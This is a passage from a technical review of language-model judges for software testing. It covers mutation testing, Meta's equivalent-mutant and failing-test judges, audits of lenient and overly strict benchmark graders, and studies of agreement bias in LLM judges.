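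The answers about behaviour need a separate check. If the judge gives an input on which it says the two versions differ, running both on that input shows whether it is right. But running them can't confirm an answer of "no difference", because that tests only the inputs somebody tried. Scoring should therefore put equivalent mutants in their own category. Otherwise mutant C counts as a gap in the tests because it survived, and a judge that correctly answers "no difference" is marked wrong.

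Very few published studies have scored prompted judges against mutation runs, and none of the main ones has the judge predict an assertion and value in this way. Most research on predicting the results of mutation runs uses specially trained models. *WITNESS* (2025) describes three, Seshat, MutationBERT and SODA, which predict whether a particular test will catch a particular mutant.

### Predicting test quality without running anything

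The closest thing to a test of prompted judges is in the work of Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026), in *RM-RF*. Their model reads a source file, its existing tests and one new test, and answers three yes-or-no questions:

- Will the tests compile and run successfully with the new test included?
- Will the new test increase line coverage?
- Will it increase the share of mutants that the tests catch?

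The team got the correct answers by running every example with standard mutation tools for Java, Python and Go. They then tested several open models, first with only a prompt and then after training on examples. The scores below are weighted F1 scores, not accuracies, on 1,192 examples from projects that weren't in the training data.

| Model | Runs correctly | Adds coverage | Catches more mutants |
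|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral 22B, prompt only | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, prompt only | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, prompt only | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, trained (RM-RF) | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

Training helped most with coverage and did little for the mutation question, where the trained model was barely ahead of a larger model that was only prompted. A likely reason is that the prompt doesn't include any mutants. To tell whether a test adds coverage, a model has to work out which lines run. To tell whether the test catches more mutants, the model also has to guess which mutants the tool will create and which of those the existing tests already catch.

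Whether 0.63 is a good score depends on how often the right answer was yes, which Bruches and colleagues don't report for the 1,192 examples. Performance was also less consistent on a separate set of tests written by newer models for recently updated projects. The trained model's coverage scores fell to between 0.54 and 0.60 on that set, while its mutation scores ranged from 0.58 for Go to 0.71 for Java.

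The team also compared the overall share of useful tests with the model's estimate. A test counted as useful if it ran correctly and improved either coverage or the mutation score. For tests written by GPT-5, the model predicted 33% and the true share was 36%, but the estimate was close only because errors for different languages cancelled out. The model predicted 41% for Go, where the true share was 67%, and 27% for Java, where it was 7%. It would have badly misled someone using it to choose tests for a Java project.

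One of the larger models processed all the examples in under three hours, while building and running the projects took several days. At that speed, a rough filter could still be useful if real runs check whatever passes it. The prompted models here are small and answered only yes or no, so the results are weak evidence of how a leading model of late 2026 would do on a specific mutant with room to reason.

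### Meta's judge of equivalent mutants

ACH uses a judge for a narrower question, whether a mutant changes the program's behaviour at all. It was built to protect Meta's apps against privacy faults. All its steps that need a language model use Llama 3.1 70B, an open model released in 2024:

1. The model reads a class (a unit of code), its tests and an example of a past privacy fault, and writes a version of the class with a similar fault.
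2. The system keeps the mutant if it builds and passes all the existing tests.
3. The judge decides whether the mutant is equivalent to the original.
4. If it isn't, the model writes a test that should pass on the original and fail on the mutant. The system runs the test on both versions to make sure.

The judge's prompt contains only the two versions of the class. The judge should answer yes if they always do the same thing. Otherwise, it should answer no and explain how their behaviour can differ. Foster and colleagues report a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.47 for detecting equivalent mutants. On its own, the judge missed more than half of the equivalent mutants, and about one in five of the mutants it called equivalent did change the class's behaviour.

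With what the paper calls simple preprocessing, precision rose to 0.95 and recall to 0.96. The improvement reflects the mutants more than the judge, because about 25% of the mutants ACH generated were trivially the same as the original code, which ordinary software can detect without a language model. With rule-based tools, typically 10–15% of mutants are equivalent to the original, including the non-trivial cases. The combined scores for preprocessing and judge may not carry over to a set of mutants with fewer such easy cases.

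If the judge lets an equivalent mutant through, ACH wastes effort trying to write a test that can't exist, but this doesn't produce a bad test, because ACH accepts only tests that have failed on the mutant. If the judge rejects a real fault as equivalent, ACH never tries to write a test for it, and the mistake goes unnoticed. ACH applied this filter to 9,095 mutants from 10,795 classes and discarded 4,435 as equivalent. About 220 of those would have been real faults at a precision of 0.95, and about 930 at 0.79.

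Engineers also reviewed the finished tests, which checked the whole system, not the judge specifically. In sessions at WhatsApp and Messenger, they accepted 73% of the tests and considered 36% relevant to privacy. In an earlier trial, engineers had accepted 27 of the 29 tests they reviewed. Engineers accepted tests they thought were worth keeping, often because the tests covered unusual cases, so acceptance doesn't mean that a test would have stopped a real privacy fault.

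*Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) studies the same judging task in several programming languages. It notes that labelled examples are scarce in any one language, so it is worth asking whether a model trained on several languages can judge mutants in another.

### Meta's judge of failing tests

Catching a change is only useful if the change was unwanted. Most edits to a program are meant to change its behaviour, and a test of the old behaviour will then fail even though nothing is wrong. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has to tell unwanted changes from intended ones.

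When an engineer submits a risky change, the system tries to write tests that pass on the old code and fail on the new code. In one version, a model infers what the engineer wanted to do and lists the ways it could go wrong. The system turns those risks into mutants of the old code, writes tests that catch the mutants, and runs the tests on the engineer's actual change. At least one test passed on the old code and failed on the new code for 7.9% of the changes for which this version wrote tests. The figure was 4.0% for a simpler version, which treats the engineer's change itself as the mutant.

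Several language models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, then judge whether each failure reveals an unintended change. Each model receives the test, the error message and record of the run, the code change and its inferred purpose. It rates the likelihood of a bug as high, medium or low, and explains which behaviour changed and why that seems unexpected. The system takes the median rating and a separate score based on the probability Llama assigned to its own yes-or-no answer.

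Becker and colleagues examined 600 failures by hand and found that the judges could safely dismiss enough of them to cut the review work by about 70%. They report that over 98% of the dismissed failures really were false alarms. They call this figure precision, though it doesn't measure the share of reported bugs that were real.

The team acknowledges that this precision is weak evidence, because almost all the failures were false alarms to begin with. Suppose 10 of the 600 were real bugs. Discarding 420 failures (70%) at random would be right about 413 times, a precision of 98.3%, but would throw away about 7 of the 10 bugs. The team did not measure the judges' recall, which they would need to rule out such a loss. They believe the filter lost no real bugs, and that belief has some basis because engineers had already examined all 600 failures. But they describe that examination as an informal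 search for patterns, in which one person made an assessment and others checked it.

The judges' verdicts carry some information. The team compared failures on changes that reviewers had accepted with failures on changes that their authors had abandoned or reviewers had sent back. For the simpler version of the system, five of six statistical comparisons showed the expected difference, either more suspected bugs in the rejected changes or more dismissals in the accepted ones. For the version that infers the engineer's purpose, only one of the six did. Rejection is also a crude sign of a bug, because people abandon changes for many other reasons.

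The two model-based scores agreed little beyond chance, with a kappa of 0.20 on which failures to dismiss and 0.12 on which to treat as bugs. Their agreement with hand-written rules was close to zero. The low agreement could mean that the methods detect different things and therefore complement each other, as Becker and colleagues suggest, or that the judges are unreliable. Only a set of failures with known answers could separate the two explanations.

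In the most convincing check, the team asked 41 engineers about the most promising failures in code they had written. Eight confirmed a real problem, and four of those problems would have caused serious failures in production. About 80% of the queries were false alarms, even though people had helped choose which ones to send.

That rate was tolerable because the team described the change in behaviour and asked engineers whether it was expected, instead of sending them a failing test to debug. For example, the team might say that an expression used to be true and was now false. Engineers could then dismiss a false alarm within a few minutes. A judge of test suites could report its findings the same way, since "members now get 20% off, is that intended?" is much easier to answer than a general complaint about weak assertions.

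### What real tests miss

In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write tests for existing software in 90 tasks. The researchers ran each agent's tests on the working code, and again after replacing the relevant code with a stub that does nothing. A good set of tests passes on the working code and fails on the stub.

A stub is a very crude mutant. Tests that fail on it can detect that the feature is missing altogether, but they could still miss something like the doubled discount. Yet tests by leading agents sometimes passed even on the stub. In one task, the function processed incoming email in the document manager paperless-ngx, and the stub just returned 0. GPT-5.4 tested the function on messages that had already been read, where there was nothing to do, and checked that the result was 0 and that both messages were still there. The stub passes these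 checks because it returns 0 and leaves the messages alone. The reference tests used cases with a visible effect, such as deleting messages so that the mailbox shrinks from three messages to one.

The agents' tests also had the opposite weakness. They checked what a function should do, but rarely what it should not do or what should stay unchanged. This pattern emerged when a model graded the tests against checklists written by experts, but Raghavendra and colleagues don't say how often each gap occurred.

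A suite needs both kinds of assertion. In the shop, `final_price(600, False) == 600` checks that non-members still pay the full price. That test alone would pass even if the function never applied a discount, and the members' test alone would pass if everyone got the discount, so both are needed to show that membership matters. If an adequacy prompt covers only behaviour that must stay the same, the judge could therefore approve tests like the ones for paperless-ngx, unless it also has to name the assertion that would fail.

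Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) give more precise figures in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, a study of unnecessary changes in agents' patches. They took patches that had solved 271 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, injected 1,962 small bugs into the patched code, and ran three groups of tests on each buggy version.

| Tests | Mutants caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own tests for the task | 77.1% | 73.6–80.5% |
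| Tests that the agent added or edited | 68.1% | 63.7–72.5% |
| Existing tests in the files the agent edited | 45.6% | 41.1–50.1% |

The 45.6% covers only the old versions of the test files that the agent had edited, not the rest of the suite. Those tests were also written before the patch, without the new code in mind. The figure therefore does not mean that projects' regression suites miss more than half of all bugs.

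Charoosaei and colleagues deliberately chose faults that developers' own tests missed at the start, and they report an even lower figure. The tests detected only 14–30% of the faults that had accumulated in a project. This result shows that suites seldom begin to catch such faults later, but it doesn't measure the share of all faults that they catch.

The 77.1%, however, may be too low, because some of the surviving mutants could be equivalent. The benchmark's tests missed 449 mutants. Goel and colleagues ran short scripts that compare the outputs of the original and mutated code, and these exposed 148 of the 449. The agents' tests caught another 81, so at least 229 of the missed mutants changed the program's behaviour. If the other 220 were all equivalent, the benchmark's tests caught 87% of the real changes, so the true figure is between 77% and 87%.

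The benchmark's tests caught 89% of mutants that altered a condition but only 66% of those that altered a constant, such as a number. Mutant B in the shop alters a constant. A wrong condition often sends the program down a different path, whereas a wrong constant may change the result only for inputs that no test uses.

Catch rates like these also set a minimum accuracy for a judge, since predicting "caught" for all 1,962 mutants would be right 77.1% of the time. Mutation runs are useful for testing agreement bias because they supply many mutants that the tests miss, for which "caught" is the wrong answer.

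The gaps also affect the benchmark's scores, because a solver would still get full marks for a patch that contained one of the missed bugs. The agents' own tests caught 102 of the 449 mutants that the benchmark's tests missed, so maintainers could strengthen some tasks by adding those tests. They would have to check each test first, because an agent's test may be too strict.

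## Suspected grading defects checked by running counterexamples

A judge's verdict that a grader is too lenient implies that some wrong solution would pass, and a verdict that it is too strict implies that some correct solution would fail. A reviewer can test either verdict by writing such a solution, called a counterexample, and running the official grader on it.

For example, one task from the plotting library seaborn is to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in its inputs, x and y. The official test has values missing from both, so it might not catch a solution that fails when only x has a gap. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found such a solution among the patches that had passed. The patch drops the missing values from x and y separately, then stops with an error if the two no longer have the same length. It fails a new test in which only x has a gap.

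### What a run proves

Running a counterexample proves only that the grader accepted the solution. Someone still has to show from the instructions that the solution is wrong, which is often harder. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* similarly argues that a difference between a solution's behaviour and the reference's is strong evidence of an error only if the task allows the input and the expected result follows from the requirements.

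In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) damaged reference solutions from two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and TB-Science, by cutting the scripts short or corrupting an output file. The official tests accepted 90 of the 279 damaged versions, but a review found that only 15 of those 90 exposed a defect in the tests. The other 75 still met every requirement, in some cases because the cut had removed only a line that prints a message.

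Failing to find a counterexample proves much less, because the grader may accept a wrong solution that nobody has tried. UTBoost found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, later searched the same benchmark with a stronger method. In 251 tasks, its new tests rejected at least one patch that had previously passed. Some of those new tests were initially faulty, but excluding the affected tasks still leaves 206. *SWE-ABS* therefore found problems in at least 180 tasks where UTBoost had found none.

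### The Veritas audit

Veritas is a system in which a language model writes graders for agents' tasks. Zhang and colleagues needed official verdicts they could trust to score those graders, so they audited the official graders of six benchmarks. Their largest audit of grading code covered 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, which has a separate grading program for each task.

An auditor agent read each program and listed the conditions that separate a pass from a fail. For each condition, it wrote a near-miss, which is a wrong solution that falls just short, and an equivalent, which is a correct solution that differs from the reference. It also reported suspected defects, which then went through three checks:

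1. The cited file and line had to exist and contain the code described.
2. A second model, the refuter, saw only the finding and the source code, and tried to refute the finding. It could argue that the auditor had misread the code, that the code could never run, that another check would catch the problem first, that the behaviour was intended, that the auditor had invented numbers, or that it had exaggerated the severity. Any doubt counted against the finding.
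3. If the finding could be turned into a concrete solution, the team ran that solution through the real grader. They first checked that the reference solution got full marks on their system. A finding was confirmed only if the counterexample scored as predicted.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported by the auditor | 723 |
| Cited code that exists | 715 |
| Survived the refuter | 158 |
| Tested with a counterexample | 70 |
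| – confirmed | 36 |
| – refuted | 2 |
| – inconclusive | 31 |
| – failed to run | 1 |

Of the 38 tests with a clear result, 36 (95%) confirmed the finding. The other 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution itself didn't get full marks, so there was nothing reliable to compare the counterexample with. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to their own set-up, though a failing reference can also be a sign of a broken task.

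The 95% applies only to findings that had survived the refuter and could be run. The auditor alone reported almost nine findings per task, and only 22% of them survived. Of the rejected findings, 83% were dismissed as intended design or exaggerated severity, and only 4% as invented numbers or misread code. The auditor seems to have read the code well but misjudged which oddities mattered.

But the refuter is also a model, and its instructions were to reject anything doubtful. A finding with "exaggerated severity" may still describe a real but minor defect. Running counterexamples for a sample of the rejected findings would have shown how many real defects the refuter rejected.

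Counterexamples confirmed a defect in 27 of the 82 tasks (33%). Including findings that the refuter did not reject and no run confirmed or disproved brings the total to 62 (76%). The true share could be higher, because the auditor may have missed defects and the refuter may have rejected real ones.

To check the auditor, the team gave it two control graders, one written to be correct and one with a planted defect. It reported nothing on the first and found the defect in the second. This shows that the auditor doesn't report defects in every grader and can find at least one known defect, but two graders are far too few to estimate its error rates. The correct grader may also have been much simpler than the real ones, which average more than 500 lines of code. The lack of findings on it is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of findings on real graders that the refuter rejected. Planted defects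 would be more informative if reviews routinely included them, with many examples of each kind.

Of the 158 surviving findings, 91 were about graders that were too lenient and 29 about graders that were too strict. Another 19 were about a missing check, which usually also makes a grader lenient. In one task, the solver has to process customer transactions. The grader compares five totals but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to, so a solution that assigns them all to "unknown customer" gets full marks.

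Another grader is supposed to check a survival analysis, which estimates how long it takes for an event such as death to occur. It searches the solver's script for five text patterns, and one line of code that never runs can match all five. The grader passes a solution that replaces the survival times with random numbers. A different grader makes the opposite error and gives zero to standard syntax for SLURM, a program that schedules jobs on computer clusters.

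### Counterexamples made by rule

If a benchmark stores its reference solution as a patch or a list of steps, a simple program can produce counterexamples without an auditor. Zhang and colleagues did this for 146 airline and banking tasks in tau2-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer with tools that read and change a database. They made near-misses by removing one step or changing one value slightly, and equivalents by adding something harmless, such as an extra lookup. They also tried an empty run, in which the agent does nothing.

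- On 89 tasks, the grader gave the right verdict on every candidate.
- On 33 tasks, it rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near-miss. On average, it caught only 53% of a task's near-misses.
- On 24 tasks, the reference solution leaves the database unchanged, as it should when the agent has to refuse a request. An empty run leaves it unchanged too. On 23 of these tasks the grader checks nothing else, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks.

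No grader rejected an equivalent solution. This is only weak evidence that the graders aren't too strict, because each equivalent solution was the reference solution with a harmless addition. A solution that handled the customer's request differently would have been a harder test.

DeepSWE is a coding benchmark with tests written by hand to accept any working implementation. Zhang and colleagues consider its graders the strongest they examined. They removed one hunk (a block of changed lines) at a time from each reference patch and reran the tests. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these shortened patches still got full marks.

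They treat every patch with a hunk removed as incomplete, but some of the removed hunks may have been unnecessary. When they removed single lines instead, a shortened patch got full marks on 50 tasks, and on at least 18 of those the missing line was a comment or documentation. The count of 36 lenient graders could therefore be too high. It could also be too low, because a patch with a missing hunk is only one kind of wrong solution.

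### Five checks before trusting an official verdict

Researchers who score a judge or a new grader often treat the benchmark's own verdicts as correct. Zhang and colleagues propose five checks to decide when that is reasonable:

1. The official grader accepts the reference solution on the researchers' own system.
2. The set of candidate solutions includes some that the grader accepts and some that it rejects. Otherwise a grader that always gave the same verdict would go unnoticed.
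3. If someone deletes one check from the grader, the verdict on at least one candidate changes. This applies the idea of a mutant to the grader, and shows that the candidates exercise the check.
4. When a verdict contradicts the label a candidate was meant to have, a person decides whether the candidate or the grader is wrong.
5. Three repeated runs give the same verdicts. This matters most when the grader is itself a language model, as in the benchmark MCP-Atlas.

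The first check alone excluded 33 of 66 tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, because the reference solution failed or produced no verdict, or because the environment didn't build. Zhang and colleagues don't count these exclusions as benchmark defects. They ran all five checks only on tau2-bench and SWE-bench Verified.

Zhang and colleagues examined 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and 138 passed their checks. They acknowledge that passing is necessary for a trustworthy label but not sufficient. Each task had at most three candidates: the reference patch, an empty patch and the reference patch with one line missing. Agents make much subtler mistakes, so the checks can miss weak tests, which SWE-ABS found in about half of the same benchmark. The checks also couldn't reveal an overly strict test, because none of the candidates was an alternative correct solution.

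*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar screen that closes part of this gap. Its candidates include different valid solutions, and the set must expose a grader that accepts only the reference solution. The paper excluded 45 of 267 tasks for defects in the source benchmarks. In 35 of the 45, all from Terminal-Bench, the program that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

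### Comparing patches that passed

The patches that coding agents have already submitted for SWE-bench tasks give researchers many possible counterexamples. UTBoost has GPT-4o write extra tests for a task, then runs them on the reference patch and on agents' patches that passed the official tests. If the results differ, two authors review the tests and the patches. UTBoost found 36 tasks with weak tests across two subsets of SWE-bench, Verified and Lite.

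Yu and colleagues also found 345 wrong patches that had counted as correct, some because the tests were weak and others because the program that extracts results from the test log made mistakes, such as confusing a test's description with its name. In SWE-bench Verified, the extra tests exposed 92 wrong patches. Extraction errors had let 79 pass, two of which were also among the 92. A judge that read only the instructions, the reference patch and the tests could not detect these errors. UTBoost's main limitation is that it can't examine a task unless at least one agent has passed it.

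The study of "solved" SWE-bench issues by Wang and colleagues found that some accepted patches fail the projects' full test suites. It also compares patches more directly with a method called PatchDiff, which gives a small model, GPT-4o mini, the reference patch and an agent's patch and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. PatchDiff then runs each successful test 20 times on both patches and discards those with unstable results.

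PatchDiff found that 29.6% of the accepted patches from three coding tools behaved differently from the reference patches. One of these patches was for a sympy task in which creating an ordinary point with automatic evaluation off wrongly caused an error about imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. PatchDiff's test creates a point that does have an imaginary coordinate. The reference patch correctly rejects the point, but the agent's patch accepts it.

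Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches and found 22 certainly wrong and four correct. They couldn't judge the other 51 because the issues didn't specify the intended behaviour. In a matplotlib task, for example, the issue doesn't mention whether a saved figure should still have access to its drawing canvas after someone reloads it, and the two patches handle this differently.

The study estimates that 11% of accepted patches are wrong, counting only the certain errors. If all 51 undecided patches were wrong too, the figure would be about 31%. *Probe to Generate* cites the 29.6% as the share of wrong patches, but the study treats a difference only as a reason to suspect that a patch is wrong.

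SWE-ABS goes further than UTBoost by creating plausible wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writing new tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted patches, or 20%. Yu and colleagues call all the rejected patches incorrect, and they assigned an error type to each of the 100 they categorized. Since Wang and colleagues couldn't decide on two thirds of their sample, some of those 100 may also be defensible.

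The paper's main example is debatable. The Django task is to pass a database password through an environment variable, whose value must be text. The reference patch converts the password to text first, and the new test uses a password that isn't text, which makes 25 accepted patches fail. But the issue, at least as the paper summarizes it, doesn't require such passwords to work.

A review of all 500 tasks found 53 whose new tests demanded details specific to the reference patch. The team corrected these tests before reporting the 20%. Leaving out the 53 tasks lowers that figure to 15%. Tasks with a faulty new test made up 10.6% of the total. The paper calls this share a false-negative rate, but it doesn't show how many correct patches those tests rejected.

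*Probe to Generate* tries to prevent such mistakes automatically. It keeps a new test only if the reference patch passes, a deliberately altered version fails, and rewritten versions of the reference with the same behaviour still pass. A language model also screens the tests for details specific to the reference. The rewritten versions can expose a test that depends on how the code is written, but not one that requires one of several acceptable behaviours, because they all behave exactly like the reference.

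### Graders written by models tend to be too strict

The official graders in the Veritas audit were mostly too lenient, but graders written by models were usually too strict. On 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, Veritas's graders rejected 97% of empty runs and 89% of the damaged solutions that the official tests also rejected, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

Yin and colleagues found the same pattern when 19 models wrote graders for 222 tasks. Depending on the model, the graders rejected 79–96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21–70% of valid ones. In the detailed records for nine of the models, 88–96% of the rejections of valid solutions came from graders that rejected every solution to their task. Such a grader would look perfect if it were tested only on invalid solutions.

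In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a grader with a list of permitted tools that omitted a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes. The grader rejected all nine valid solutions because they used that lookup. The model tried to test its grader, but the test never completed successfully, and its sample solution didn't use the lookup. Yin and colleagues found other cases where the model's tests passed because its sample solutions relied on the same mistaken assumption as the grader.

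The contrast is partly because benchmark builders normally try their graders on the reference solution, whereas these models had to write graders without seeing one. Lenient graders are also easier to expose with counterexamples. An auditor can often make a wrong solution by removing a step from the reference, but has to solve the task again to produce a truly different correct one. An audit can therefore find mostly lenient graders even if strict ones are just as common.

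When a judge finds a lenient grader and writes a stricter test to fix it, maintainers should also run the new test on at least one correct solution that differs from the reference before adding it to the benchmark.

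## Experiments on agreement bias

A judge with agreement bias accepts nearly all good cases, but also many bad ones. It therefore has high specificity and low recall in detecting bad cases. Most papers on this bias count good cases as positives, so they call this a high "true positive rate" and a low "true negative rate".

The bias is easy to overlook when bad cases are rare. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, had language models judge whether AI agents had completed tasks on websites and desktop computers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 96% of the successful attempts and flagged only 34% of the failed ones. Its accuracy was only 55% because the agents failed at most of the tasks. If only 7.5% of the attempts had failed, the same judge would have been 91% accurate.

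### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

Bad cases were about as rare in *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), which tested 14 models as judges of feedback for students. Each model wrote comments to help fix 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. All 14 models then judged every model's comments as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the 5,973 comments from six of the models and found 453 (7.6%) invalid, because they gave wrong advice or referred to code that wasn't in the program.

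Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but also more than 75% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest recall and the lowest specificity. The accuracy and precision below are calculated from the published rates and the experts' counts.

| Judge | Specificity | Recall | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 92% | undefined |
| Judge with 96% specificity and 25% recall | 96% | 25% | 91% | 34% |
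| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 54% | 82% | 21% |
| Veto by any four of the 14 judges | 96% | 31% | 91% | 36% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro finds more than half of the bad comments but has the lowest accuracy in the table. About four in five of its flags would be wrong, so it is a good choice only if somebody checks them.

Jain and colleagues report that the judges tended to overestimate the share of valid comments, but the largest error by a single judge was an underestimate. That judge estimated that 75.2% of Qwen Coder Plus's comments were valid, when the true figure was 92.8%.

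The prompt may also have encouraged approval. It attributed the comments to a "Teaching Assistant", showed the assistant's corrected program and included a worked example in which the judge praises a comment as valid, but it also warned that comments might be invalid. Jain and colleagues didn't try other wordings, so their results can't show how much of the leniency came from the prompt.

### Why a majority vote fails

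Jain and colleagues first combined the judges by majority vote, which accepts a comment if at least eight of the 14 judges do. A typical judge accepts three out of four invalid comments, so most invalid comments get at least eight votes. The majority vote rejected only 19.2% of invalid comments.

Voting works best when judges make different mistakes. If 14 judges each had a recall of 25% and erred independently, only about 2% of the invalid comments would get past all of them. But all 14 judges missed the same 26% to 29% of the invalid comments (the paper gives both figures), so no voting rule could have a recall much above 74%. Reaching 74% would require flagging every comment that at least one judge objected to, which could reject up to 42% of the valid ones.

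Their alternative is a minority veto, which flags a comment if at least four judges call it invalid. This raised recall to 30.9%, with a specificity of 95.5%. The veto also handles missing verdicts better. The judges failed to return a usable verdict in 9.7% of cases, and the majority rule in effect counted those as votes against the comment. That rule's estimate of a model's share of valid comments was off by as much as 14.8 percentage points. Repairing the badly formatted verdicts cut its largest error to 4.8 points, compared with 2.8 for the veto after the same repairs.

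The 2.8-point error is in the estimated share of valid comments, and it doesn't show how accurately the veto judges individual comments. At the published rates, the veto would miss about 313 invalid comments and wrongly flag about 248 valid ones. These mistakes nearly cancel out, so the estimated share is close to the truth. A maintainer who deleted every flagged comment would remove 248 valid comments and only 140 invalid ones.

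The threshold of four also came from the labelled data. A different set of judges, or material with more defects, could need a different threshold, which would take more labels to find.

### Correcting the total with a small labelled set

If the aim is to estimate how many cases are bad, the judges' errors can be part of the calculation. Suppose a share dᵢ of model i's comments is invalid, and judge j has recall rⱼ and specificity sⱼ. The judge should then accept this share of the comments:

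(1 − dᵢ)sⱼ + dᵢ(1 − rⱼ)

The first term covers valid comments that the judge accepts, and the second covers invalid comments that it misses. With 14 models and 14 judges, Jain and colleagues had 196 observed acceptance rates and 42 unknowns. Their regression fits the unknowns to the observed rates, with a penalty for departing from the values known from the experts' labels. The penalty is heaviest for errors in recall.

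Without any labels, the regression was off by up to 15.8 points. This isn't surprising, because very different values can produce the same acceptance rates. The formula can also be written as sⱼ − dᵢ(sⱼ + rⱼ − 1). A judge with a specificity of 96% and a recall of 25% accepts 94.4% of comments if 7.6% are invalid. With a recall of 46%, it would accept the same share if 3.8% were invalid. We can find out which is true by labelling comments, but not by collecting more unlabelled ones.

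Labels for one model's comments were enough to match the best veto, and labels for five models' comments reduced the largest error to 1.2 points. That last figure makes the result look slightly better than it is, because calibrating on five of the six labelled models leaves only one for testing. The "largest" error is therefore that one model's error, averaged over the six possible choices of test model. Annotating five models' comments took an estimated 200 hours.

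The method assumes that a judge has the same recall for every model's comments. That assumption would be risky across benchmarks, where the kinds of defect vary. Aggarwal and Hu's panel, for example, had much lower recall on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench. The regression also estimates only how many cases are bad, so a maintainer can't use it to find which items to repair.

### Leniency or inability

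A judge may have low recall either because it detects a possible defect but approves the test or item anyway, or because it doesn't detect the defect at all.

An early attempt to measure leniency came from Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, who had models grade answers to 400 trivia questions. They assumed that a judge reaches the correct verdict with probability P_c, and otherwise answers "correct" with probability P₊. This gives:

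recall = 1 − (1 − P_c)P₊

specificity = P_c + (1 − P_c)P₊

Llama 2 70B had an estimated P_c of 0.66 and P₊ of 0.99, so it nearly always approved when it didn't know. These estimates imply that it catches 66% of wrong answers (its recall) and accepts almost 100% of correct ones (its specificity). GPT-4 Turbo had a P_c of 0.87 and a P₊ of 0.69, which gives a recall of 91% and a specificity of 96%. Most of the judges leaned towards approval, but JudgeLM 7B, a small model trained for judging, had a P₊ of only 0.19.

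The model treats every answer as equally hard to judge, which doesn't fit the errors Thakur and colleagues found. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that gave part of the required answer. One example lists the Tudor monarchs as "Edward" and "Mary" instead of Edward VI and Mary I. A general willingness to approve can't explain such a large difference. The judge may have failed to detect what was missing, or it may have accepted a partial answer as sufficient.

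Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish judgment errors from judgment biases. A judge makes a judgment error when it lacks the knowledge or reasoning to assess the case. A judgment bias is a systematic change in verdicts caused by something irrelevant to the quality of the case. To detect a bias, an experimenter therefore has to keep the case the same and change something else. Jain and colleagues didn't do this, so some of the low recall they call agreeableness may be due to inability.

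### Describing success before seeing the case

Andrade and colleagues did make such a comparison. They collected about 1,300 attempts by agents at tasks such as buying the cheapest product of a certain kind. In one case, the agent searched for the product, clicked on the first result and put it in the cart, without comparing prices or checking out. The judge approved the attempt and gave reasons for calling it correct. The judge had been prompted not to assume that the work was right or wrong.

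Their remedy splits the judgment into two calls:

1. The judge sees the task and the opening screen, but not what the agent did. It describes how people normally complete such a task.
2. The judge receives its own description along with the full record of the attempt, and gives a verdict.

The table shows some of their results, averaged over the web and desktop tasks.

| Judge | Recall, one step | Recall, two steps | Specificity, one step | Specificity, two steps |
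|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 34% | 51% | 96% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40% | 65% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 78% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% |

The model has to describe the task and judge the attempt in separate calls. On the web tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of 47% with the ordinary prompt. Combining both steps in one call raised recall only to 49%, while two calls with nearly the same wording raised it to 67%. A specially written first prompt raised it to 71%. A judge that can already see the attempt tends to describe success in a way that fits it. The improvement also suggests that the model's original misses were not always because it couldn't recognize the failures, since it caught many more without any new information.

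Other remedies helped much less. Taking the most common of eight verdicts from the same model barely raised its recall, from 47% to 48%, and giving it a web search tool lowered recall to 44%. Rescaling the judge's numerical scores hardly helped either, because 74% of them were already at the top of the scale. Changing the labels had a larger effect. Recall on the web tasks was 36% when the judge could choose only "success" or "failure", and 47% when it could also choose "partial success", which Andrade and colleagues counted as a failure.

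The main drawback of the two-step method is that the judge rejects more good work. On the web tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash's specificity fell from 90% to 84%. Some of those rejections are defensible, because the benchmark's scripts accept an agent that buys the first product it sees if that product is the cheapest. Others are mistakes. In one task, the user would accept an item from either Ohio or Pennsylvania, but the judge required the cheapest item across both states. The agent had already succeeded, but it ran out of steps trying to meet that requirement.

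When Andrade and colleagues used the judge to supervise an agent on the web tasks, wrong rejections turned success into failure on fewer than 1% of tasks. The agent completed 45% of the tasks alone, 46% with an ordinary judge and 54% with the two-step judge. The ordinary judge raised token use to 1.5 times that of the agent alone, and the two-step judge raised it to 2.2 times.

### Asking for approval or asking for defects

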